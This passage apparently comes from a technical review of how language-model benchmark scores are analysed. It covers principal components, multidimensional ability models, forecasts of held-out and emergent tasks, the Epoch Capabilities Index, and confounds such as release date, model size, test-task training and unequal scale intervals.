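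Longer tests also correlate more strongly, because luck affects them less. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.63 among their six shortest tests, compared with 0.73 among all 12. They suggest that test length is one reason the general factor is larger in language models than in people, where it typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

Analysts who don't standardise the scores give more weight to benchmarks on which models differ more. In the 2024 data, the standard deviation of scores was 31 points on a high-school history test and 11 on a set of elementary mathematics questions, so history would contribute about eight times as much variance as mathematics to a principal component analysis of the raw scores. Epoch AI instead applied a logit transformation, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. On this scale, a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts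 for more than a rise from 50 to 60, so nearly saturated benchmarks still help to distinguish models.

Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, and each way of handling the gaps has a drawback. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used only the 19 models with scores on all five of its benchmarks, which is a small sample. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This keeps more models but probably strengthens the main pattern, because the filled-in scores follow it by construction. A third option is to compute each correlation from all models with scores on both benchmarks, but some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. A correlation of 0.7 among five models is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to nearly 1.

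### The component that looks like Claude

Epoch AI ran its component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The listed weights in the first component are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond. The first component therefore mainly reflects that some models do better than others on nearly everything.

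The second component has its largest positive weights on The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and on OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which test whether a model can operate a computer. Its largest negative weights are on VideoMME (−0.35), which tests video understanding, on another visual test (−0.28) and on the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. Epoch AI therefore called the component "Claudiness".

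The second component was only slightly larger than its counterpart in random data, so the evidence for it is weak. Epoch AI still considers it informative because it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work through a programming task. If a single ability governed every skill, that focus should also have produced exceptional results in advanced mathematics, and it didn't. A large first component would appear if one ability drove all the scores, but also if developers invested separately in every skill their customers want.

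### Four axes instead of one

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as well as AI models. For each benchmark, the expected score is

expected score = c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b).

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and each a is the weight of one ability on that benchmark. S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and c is the score from guessing. The difficulty b is the weighted sum of abilities needed to score halfway between c and 1. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single estimate.

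The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on one of them:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
| --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA's science questions, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and the Remote Labor Index |
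| Legacy question answering | Older tests, such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

To compare versions, they used each one to predict every score from the other scores, then added up the log-probabilities it gave to the actual scores. This works like pretraining loss with the sign reversed, so a higher total is better. The table shows how far each version's total fell below the final version's.

| Version | Shortfall in total log-probability |
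| --- | --- |
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 |
| Three axes, with two extra assumptions | 191 ± 14 |
| Four axes, without the extra assumptions | 107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, with both (final version) | 0 |

The improvement from one dimension to four is far larger than its uncertainty, but it doesn't show that AI models alone need four dimensions. Science and engineering graduates score 98 percent on ARC-AGI, while highly skilled non-experts score only 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking of abilities can fit both, so some of the improvement must come from putting people and models on the same scale.

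The axes also depend on two extra assumptions, because only 6 percent of the table is filled in and the average test-taker has about six scores. The assumptions are that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and that a new release in a model line is probably better than the one before it. Without both, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. Ten runs that used both produced matching axes, but four of them placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis.

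The legacy axis may reflect when people ran the tests more than a separate skill. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and many of those models already scored around 90 percent. No current frontier model has a score on any of the eight, so these models' positions on the axis come from the assumption that newer releases are better.

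## Can a few capability dimensions predict scores on other tasks?

Researchers choose capability dimensions to reproduce a particular table of scores, so a good fit to that table doesn't show that the dimensions can predict anything else. A better test is to forecast scores on a benchmark that wasn't used to compute the dimensions, preferably for models stronger than those used to fit the forecast. Ruan and colleagues ran a series of such tests.

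### From eight benchmarks to a forecast

They started from the scores of their 77 base models, which ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (which tests truthfulness) and XWinograd (pronoun questions in several languages). Three principal components explained about 97 percent of the variance, and the first alone explained nearly 80 percent. They interpret the first as general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

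Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit):

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν.

S is the model's position on the component, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. The other two components followed similar lines less closely.

To forecast accuracy on a new task, they fitted one formula to models from all the families:

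accuracy = (1 − h) + h × σ(β·S + α).

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β·S is a weighted sum of the model's three positions. The constant α shifts the curve, and h sets its floor, the score of a very weak model. In most fits h was 1, which puts the floor at zero.

The table works through an invented task with one dimension, h = 1, α = −1 and β = 0.5.

| Position S | 0.5 × S − 1 | Forecast accuracy |
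| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% |

The forecast requires the model's scores on the eight benchmarks, so to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to extrapolate the family's line. For example, if the family has reached S = 2 and gains 2 units for every tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with ten times the compute would reach S = 4, and the formula would forecast an accuracy of 73 percent. Any error in the extrapolated position would add to the formula's own error.

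### Equivalent compute

A position such as S = 4 is hard to interpret on its own, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a reference family, Llama-2, would need to get the same forecast score. If Llama-2 gained 2 units of S per tenfold increase in compute, moving from 0 to 6 in the invented example would be equivalent to increasing Llama-2's compute a thousandfold.

The published figures provide a check on the conversion. The table shows the results of applying the fitted GSM8K formula to four models' benchmark scores. This formula is for models that answer directly instead of writing out their reasoning. Compute is in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

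| Model | Estimated training compute | Llama-2-equivalent compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 79 |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 845 |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 44 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 23 | 605 |

The formula's estimates for the Llama-2 models are close to their true compute, as they should be. BLOOM, a multilingual model, performs like a Llama-2 model trained with about a ninth as much compute, and Phi-2 performs like one trained with 27 times as much. Part of Phi-2's advantage comes from synthetic training text, and Ruan and colleagues point out that their estimate leaves out the compute used to generate that text. Benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data would also make its equivalent compute too high.

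Equivalent compute also depends on the task. Phi-2's figure rises from 605 to about 1,280 with the formula for GSM8K when models do write out their reasoning. Equivalent compute therefore expresses one forecast and is not a fixed property of the model.

### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. They compared the formula's errors with those of a similar curve based on training compute alone. They also computed the components from the weaker models only, so that no information leaked from the models they were predicting.

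The main tests covered four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the weaker models already scored close to 100 percent, which made the forecasts too easy. The compute limit was therefore cut to a quarter for those two tasks, and GSM8K was removed from the eight benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points of accuracy.

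| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from three components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The components predicted scores better than compute did on every task, and model size was an even worse predictor than compute. This is probably because the same amount of compute leads to very different abilities in different model families, as the differences between BLOOM and Phi-2 suggest.

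These results also bear on the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly as models scale. A single family has perhaps five models, too few to reliably distinguish a steep curve from a jump. With dozens of models, scores on the four tasks followed smooth curves. On word unscrambling, the fitted formula gives 9 percent accuracy at the compute of Llama-2 7B and 43 percent at that of Llama-2 70B. The forecasts still needed some models that scored slightly above chance. Where very few did, as on the Persian questions, the range of plausible forecasts was wider.

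The size of this advantage is uncertain. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because that number gave the best forecasts in most of their experiments, so the reported errors are probably somewhat too low. But they tested other ways of dividing the models into weaker and stronger ones, and three components clearly beat both compute and model size in 7 of 8 setups. They also forecast from compute within a single model family, which avoids comparing different training recipes. In both families they used, Qwen1.5 and OPT, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

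The components failed to match the trend when the task was to transliterate text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests the skills it requires. No choice of weights can capture an ability that the benchmarks don't measure.

The regression weights are weak evidence of which skills a task uses. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the multilingual pronoun test XWinograd has the largest weight (34.3), ahead of HumanEval (20.4), while WinoGrande, another pronoun test, has a weight of −8.0. The benchmark scores rise and fall together, so the regression can produce similar forecasts from very different weights.

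### Agents and written-out reasoning

AgentBench and AgentBoard test whether a model can complete tasks that take many steps, such as operating software. For these tests, Ruan and colleagues used post-trained models and computed a new set of components from seven standard benchmarks. They held out the top 10 percent of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The typical prediction error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard.

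These are impressive forecasts from models no stronger than GPT-3.5, but they were tested on only three held-out scores. When a fifth of the models were held out on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low. A comparison with training compute wasn't possible because the developers of the closed models hadn't published how much they used.

HumanEval had the largest weight on both benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that programming ability matters for agents. That link is more plausible than the one between pronouns and subtraction, but it comes from the same kind of regression.

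They also forecast the benefit of two prompting techniques on GSM8K. One was chain-of-thought prompting. The other was self-consistency, in which the model writes several solutions and the most common answer wins. They fitted a separate curve for each way of prompting and left GSM8K out of the benchmarks that define the components. The fitted formulas give the following accuracies:

| Llama-2-equivalent compute | Direct answer | Chain of thought | One randomly sampled solution | Most common answer of five |
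| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as Llama-2 7B | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Same as Llama-2 70B | 17% | 61% | 55% | 66% |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds about 10 points for the weaker model and 44 for the stronger one. Taking the most common of five answers instead of a single sampled solution adds about 4 points for the weaker model and 12 for the stronger one. The components predicted these scores for stronger models better than compute did. But on BIG-Bench Hard, compute alone predicted scores reasonably well with and without chain-of-thought prompting, perhaps because averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise.

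The table also shows that a model at one position on the capability dimensions can score 17 or 61 percent on the same questions, depending on how it is prompted. A formula fitted to one way of using models therefore can't be applied to another.

### Predictions registered in advance

Forecasters who already have the test results can adjust their method until it works. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then applied them to 20 base models released between then and 1 September. The new models came from eight families and included Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The forecasts were accurate on the four emergent tasks. On GSM8K with direct answers they were "a bit off", but still better than forecasts based on compute.

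They also fitted new formulas for three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, and these again predicted stronger models' scores better than compute did. They left out IFEval and MuSR because the open models barely beat a trivial baseline on them, and MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict from the original benchmarks. The three successes therefore come from benchmarks that were neither too hard for the open models nor too easy to predict.

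This is good evidence that the formulas don't fit only the models available in May 2024. It is weaker evidence about models built very differently, since all 20 came out within a few months and were base models like the ones used for fitting.

### Choosing a dozen models instead of 47

Fitting one of these formulas requires no training, but it does require running every model on the new task. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for small sets of models that would give nearly the same curve as the full set. Using a criterion from the statistical theory of experimental design, they picked the set with the lowest expected forecast error across all the models.

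With one dimension measured from its average, the expected error is proportional to the sum of S² over all the models divided by the sum of S² over the chosen ones. If five models lie at −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, the sum over all of them is 20. Choosing the models at −3 and 3 gives 20 ÷ 18, or about 1.1, while choosing those at −1 and 1 gives 20 ÷ 2 = 10. Widely spaced models therefore give a much better estimate of the curve's slope than models bunched in the middle. With three dimensions, the chosen models also have to differ in their mix of abilities.

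The researchers searched over whole families and always kept Llama-2. These are their recommended sets:

| Number of models | Families |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Llama-2, Mixtral, Phi, MPT |
| 12 | Llama-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-Coder, Falcon |
| 20 | Llama-2, Mixtral, Qwen, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, MPT, Falcon |

In the GSM8K prompting experiments, forecasts from 12 chosen models were about as accurate as forecasts from all 47, while randomly chosen sets did much worse even with 16 models. The model families are now old, but the same procedure works for newer ones. Zhang and colleagues use a related method to choose which models to evaluate when estimating the highest score that post-training can reach. Their method recovered nearly the same curves as the full evaluation with about a fifth of the budget, weighted by model size.

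### One number for every model

The eight benchmarks of Ruan and colleagues had less than 1 percent of their scores missing. Models of different generations rarely take the same tests, so a longer history requires a way to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did this with a single capability number per model:

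score = σ(a × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method estimates all three together from the available scores by minimising the squared errors with a small penalty on extreme values. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, the method fixes WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its steepness at 1.

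Models that have taken several benchmarks link them together. Take two invented tests, each with a steepness of 2:

| Model | Capability | Score on easy test | Score on hard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 73% (measured) | 5% (measured) |
| B | 1.0 | 88% (measured) | 12% (forecast) |
| C | 2.0 | 98% (forecast) | 50% (measured) |

Model A took both tests. Its scores correspond to inputs of 1 and about −3 to the S-shaped curve. Dividing the difference of about 4 by the steepness, 2, shows that the hard test is about 2 units more difficult than the easy one. We can then place B and C on the same scale and predict each model's score on the test it missed. With real data the steepness is also unknown, so the method needs several models that took both tests. Ho and colleagues used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

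They estimated 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores come in. It rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at each ECI value. These curves are informative only where they rise, because near 0 or 100 percent a wide range of ECI values corresponds to almost the same score.

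### How well one number predicts held-out scores

Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The predictions explained 86 percent of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 points. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent did just as well, so the exact shape of the curve matters little here.

The 86 percent includes the easy part of the problem, predicting that old models do badly on hard benchmarks and new ones do well on easy benchmarks. Explaining why models score differently on the same benchmark is harder. The fitted numbers explained an average of 71 percent of the variance between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Both figures measure how well the formula matches the scores used to fit it, so they are weaker evidence about new models.

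The index also predicts METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60 percent of METR's models and checked it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

It gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, at 2.65. The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in capability. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a doubling took roughly 5 points on that scale.

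The combined number predicted models' horizons better than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its forecasts were worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. That is surprising, since METR's tasks also involve software.

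As with the correlations between benchmarks, the wide range of models makes a high R² easier to get. The link to time horizons is more useful for roughly estimating the length of tasks a model can handle than for deciding which of two leading models can handle longer tasks.

### Where the errors fall

One number doesn't capture everything, because some of the remaining errors depend on which company developed the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast is too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests geography from images, Gemini models do better than forecast and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for images. This pattern matches the "Claudiness" component found in much the same data.

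For this reason, Epoch AI also computes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each on the same scale as the general one. A model might have a general ECI of 155 but a mathematics index of 160, which means its mathematics scores are typical of a model with a general ECI of 160. A specialised model can have a low general index even if it is very capable in its own field. The index for a particular field is therefore more useful to someone who cares only about that field, although the general index draws on many more scores and is less noisy.

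When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, researchers can tell that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Forecasts based on these overestimates would predict progress later than it happens. The same problem prevents forecasts of threshold tasks from loss.

Developers may also train for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by computing capability separately from benchmarks that major developers had reported and from the others. Models' capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI still warns that developers of open-weight models seem to optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between open and closed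 models.

### Reasoning models and newer agents

Ruan and colleagues finished their tests just before reasoning models became common. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Ruan and colleagues say that their method still needs testing with fine-tuning and with heavy use of compute at answering time, and reasoning models involve both. Their chain-of-thought results suggest that reasoning models would need a new curve, because writing out the reasoning changed the score at a given position by up to 44 points. The components might still work once someone fitted that curve to enough reasoning models.

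The capability index has been partly tested on reasoning models, since its data include o1, o3 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the straight-line trend in frontier capability from September 2024, just before the first of these models appeared. They chose that date as the hardest case. The trend slightly underestimated frontier capability over the following year, and every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. This tests how fast capability rises over time, not how well a known capability predicts a score.

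Over the whole period they studied, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). They estimate that if this rate continues, the best models will have a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). This forecast extrapolates both the capability trend and the line that converts capability to task length well beyond any model in their data.

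Forecasts from compute alone have a similar problem with newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that official base models score close to the highest level that post-training reaches on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval. A base model's scores are therefore a good guide to an assistant's knowledge, but a much weaker one to its mathematics or how well it follows instructions. For those skills, it is safer to compute the dimensions from the post-trained model's own scores, as Ruan and colleagues did for agents.

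## Does the main dimension measure ability, model scale or release date?

Capability dimensions can forecast scores well without measuring an ability. Later models do better than earlier ones on nearly every test, and larger models usually do better than smaller ones. Either pattern can produce a dominant first component even if no common ability explains the scores.

Suppose that writing code and answering history questions are unrelated skills, but developers work on both every year. Across several generations of models, both scores follow the same upward trend, which has a standard deviation of 20 points. Each model's two scores also vary independently around that trend, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a shared variance of 20² = 400 and a total variance of 400 + 5² = 425 each, so they correlate at 400 ÷ 425 = 0.94 across all models. Within one generation the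 trend is constant, so the correlation is 0.

With five such skills, the first component would account for 95 percent of the variance across all generations but only about 20 percent within one generation, the lowest share possible with five benchmarks. The figures would be the same if the shared variation came from a general ability, so a table of scores that spans many years can't distinguish the two explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare models from the same period or subtract the trend.

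Epoch AI's caution about benchmarks that span many years applies to FrontierMath as well as METR's Time Horizons, although current models differ on both.

### Subtracting the release date

David Krakauer tested the effect of release date in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the scores are missing. In a subset of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance. For each of those benchmarks, he fitted a straight line of score against release date and analysed the residuals.

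Release date explained between 47 percent (GSM8K) and 72 percent (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After he removed its effect, the first component still explained 77 percent of the remaining variance. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. Models that beat the average for their release date on one test therefore tended to beat it on the others. In the invented example the correlation would have vanished, so a shared trend over time can't be the whole explanation. But removing the time trend doesn't control for model size. A large and a small model released in the same month may still score differently on every test because of their sizes.

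Krakauer also ran the analysis separately for four periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. He argues that in the second period every developer trained larger transformers on more data, so all skills improved together. Developers then began to specialise, with reasoning models, mixture-of-experts designs and extra training on code.

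The figure for the last period is very weak evidence. Krakauer calls it a descriptive observation, because four models on four benchmarks are too few for his significance test. When he randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, the first component reached 64 percent about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance would produce such a share more often.

The fall from 92 to 80 percent rests on more data, but the periods' different lengths could also explain it. Krakauer argues that release date can't explain the fall because models within a period came out at nearly the same time. That is fair for the third period, which lasted six months, but the second lasted 13. He estimates that scores on MATH rose by 34 points a year, so the second period includes much more of the trend that strengthens correlations.

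Pooling old and new models hides any such change. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and recomputed the components, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90 percent, because the gap between old and new models was much larger than the differences among the newest ones.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so the remainders of each model's scores must add up to about zero. Five remainders of equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and he found −0.24. The differences between pairs are more informative, since MATH and GPQA stayed positively correlated (0.59),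 as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53).

### Model size as a hidden cause

Researchers borrowed factor analysis from psychology, where no known number strongly predicts a person's score on most tests. For language models, parameter count comes close to being such a number. Kearns argues in an Oxford master's thesis that a factor analysis that doesn't account for parameter count will recover it, because the method extracts whatever the scores have most in common. Earlier factor studies showed signs of this. The comprehension factor of Burnell and colleagues correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, and in the 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, size explained about a quarter of the variance in the general factor.

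Kearns tested the argument on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, using their scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. A standard factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared, and model size explained 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues use, gave a similar result. The first component always accounted for at least 73 percent of the variance, and in a typical run size explained 53 percent of the differences between models on it. Neither analysis used model size as an input.

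Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size an explicit input:

capability = w × ln(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to the task.

Each capability has its own w, which sets how fast it grows with the log of parameter count. If w is 0.5, a model with 70 billion parameters should be 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15 units ahead of one with 7 billion. Two models with 7 billion parameters have the same expected capability, and the remainder accounts for any difference between them. As in ordinary factor analysis, the error term accounts for variation specific to a single task.

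The scores also go through a transformation, ln((score − c) ÷ (1 − score)), where c is the score from guessing. It turns the S-shaped relation between size and score into a straight line. Kearns tried several combinations of the two changes, and the thesis reports the factors for three of them:

| Scores | Size included? | Largest factor | Second factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untransformed | No | 72% | 16% |
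| Transformed | No | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% |

In the table, the dominant factor split in two as soon as Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size then changed almost nothing. This suggests that the transformation caused the split, whereas Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be illusory. In the final version, size still explains between 38 and 55 percent of the differences on the three largest factors. The structured model therefore shows how the capabilities depend on size, but it doesn't yield capabilities that are independent of it.

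The gains in fit are also mixed. On the transformed scores, adding size lowered the Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This is a clear improvement, though much of it may only reflect that size helps predict scores. Another fit index, for which 0.95 is the usual standard for a good fit, fell slightly from 0.984 to 0.978.

To test prediction, Kearns left out one task at a time and computed capabilities from the other 18. A straight line fitted to the weakest 80 percent of scores on the missing task then had to predict the strongest 20 percent. The average squared errors, on the transformed scale, were:

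| Predictor | Average squared error | Without Temporal Sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70 percent of that difference came from one task, Temporal Sequences (last column). These results are weak evidence for replacing principal components with the structured model.

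The bottom row gives a more direct test of whether the first component only measures model size. If it did, size should predict the missing task about as well as the components do, but the error from using size was more than twice as large. Among the model families that Ruan and colleagues studied, BLOOM had much more training compute than Phi-2 but scored far worse, which also suggests that the component measures more than size.

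### The general dimension after removing size

Kearns also removed the effect of size directly, by fitting an S-shaped curve of score against size for each task and analysing the distances from the curve. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The variance captured by the first component, the general dimension, fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a total of 19, which is still about half.

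That remainder may reflect more than ability. Models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training text and in their post-training, and each of these can raise many scores at once. Many of the 4,395 models are also probably variants of the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, but Kearns kept every model with complete results.

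Subtracting the effect of size may also remove part of the ability being measured. Older children read better and do harder sums than younger ones, largely because they have had more schooling. Subtracting the effect of schooling shows which children do well for their age, but it leaves out real abilities that schooling gave them. If larger models likewise reason better because they are larger, 0.48 is a low estimate of what the tasks have in common. It is the right figure for choosing between models of one size, but not for predicting how much better a larger model will be.

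### Training for the test

Developers have also changed how they prepare models for tests, which gives later models an advantage that doesn't come from scale or general ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe a growing set of practices that use knowledge of the test tasks during training. They distinguish this from leaking the test questions and don't consider it malpractice. The multiple-choice questions that DeepSeek added to its training data fit this description.

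Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted accuracy on MMLU against pretraining compute. Newer models seemed to make better use of compute than older ones, and high accuracy seemed to appear only above a certain scale. To adjust for differences in how well the models were prepared for the task, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. They report that old and new models then followed the same scaling law, and that accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. On this benchmark, most of the apparent progress over several years at a given amount of compute came from better preparation for the task.

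Preparation of this kind can strengthen the main component. If every developer started training models on the formats of all the popular tests in the same year, and scores rose by 10 points on each, the rise would look like a gain in general ability on the main component. But it wouldn't carry over to a new test in an unfamiliar format.

The main dimension remains, however, when models are equally prepared for each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks. Model rankings then became much more consistent across benchmarks. The table of scores became "essentially rank one", meaning that one number per model and one per benchmark nearly reproduce it. This suggests that some of the smaller dimensions in ordinary benchmark tables reflect unequal preparation. The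 result doesn't settle whether the remaining dimension is ability or scale, because fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size.

The adjustment works less well for reasoning. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), fine-tuning one base model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores, so the comparison depends on which set the researchers choose. Even an official training set may not match its test, as with MMLU, whose training data focus on reading comprehension while its test covers general knowledge.

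Leaked benchmark questions are a separate problem that fine-tuning can't correct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

### A scale without equal steps

Even a dimension that ranks models correctly may not measure how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but a rise from 4 to 6 correct answers on a mathematics test need not be the same gain in mathematical ability as a rise from 7 to 9.

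The Epoch Capabilities Index converts scores to capability through an S-shaped curve, and Lewis points out that the choice of curve determines the distances between models. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, moving from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit and moving from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. A cut-off straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' data just as well, but it would space the models differently.

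The choice matters most for extrapolation. Suppose a leading model scores 40, 50 and 60 percent on a benchmark in three successive years. Both the raw score and its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), have then risen in a perfectly straight line, so the measurements can't show which scale is right. The forecasts soon part:

| Year | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds | Status |
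| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | measured |
| 5 | 80% | 77% | forecast |
| 7 | 100% | 88% | forecast |
| 8 | 110% | 92% | forecast |

An index built from many overlapping benchmarks is less affected by ceiling effects, because a model near the ceiling of one test is usually in the middle of another. Lewis accepts that a different curve relating ability to score would leave the broad picture much the same. He is more worried about the benchmarks, which designers build to separate the models available at the time. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. The index can distinguish steep benchmarks from fast progress only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

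Lewis applies this to the apparent acceleration of progress in 2024, which shows up in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, skills at which they excel. He finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in the Epoch index. METR's tasks similarly combine a set of short software actions with a set of longer tasks, and progress speeds up near where the two sets meet. If both measures have the same flaw, both could show an acceleration that never happened.

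He rightly calls the case far from conclusive. The same data also fit a real acceleration that the index measured correctly. Older benchmarks may look less steep only because recent models score near the maximum on them.

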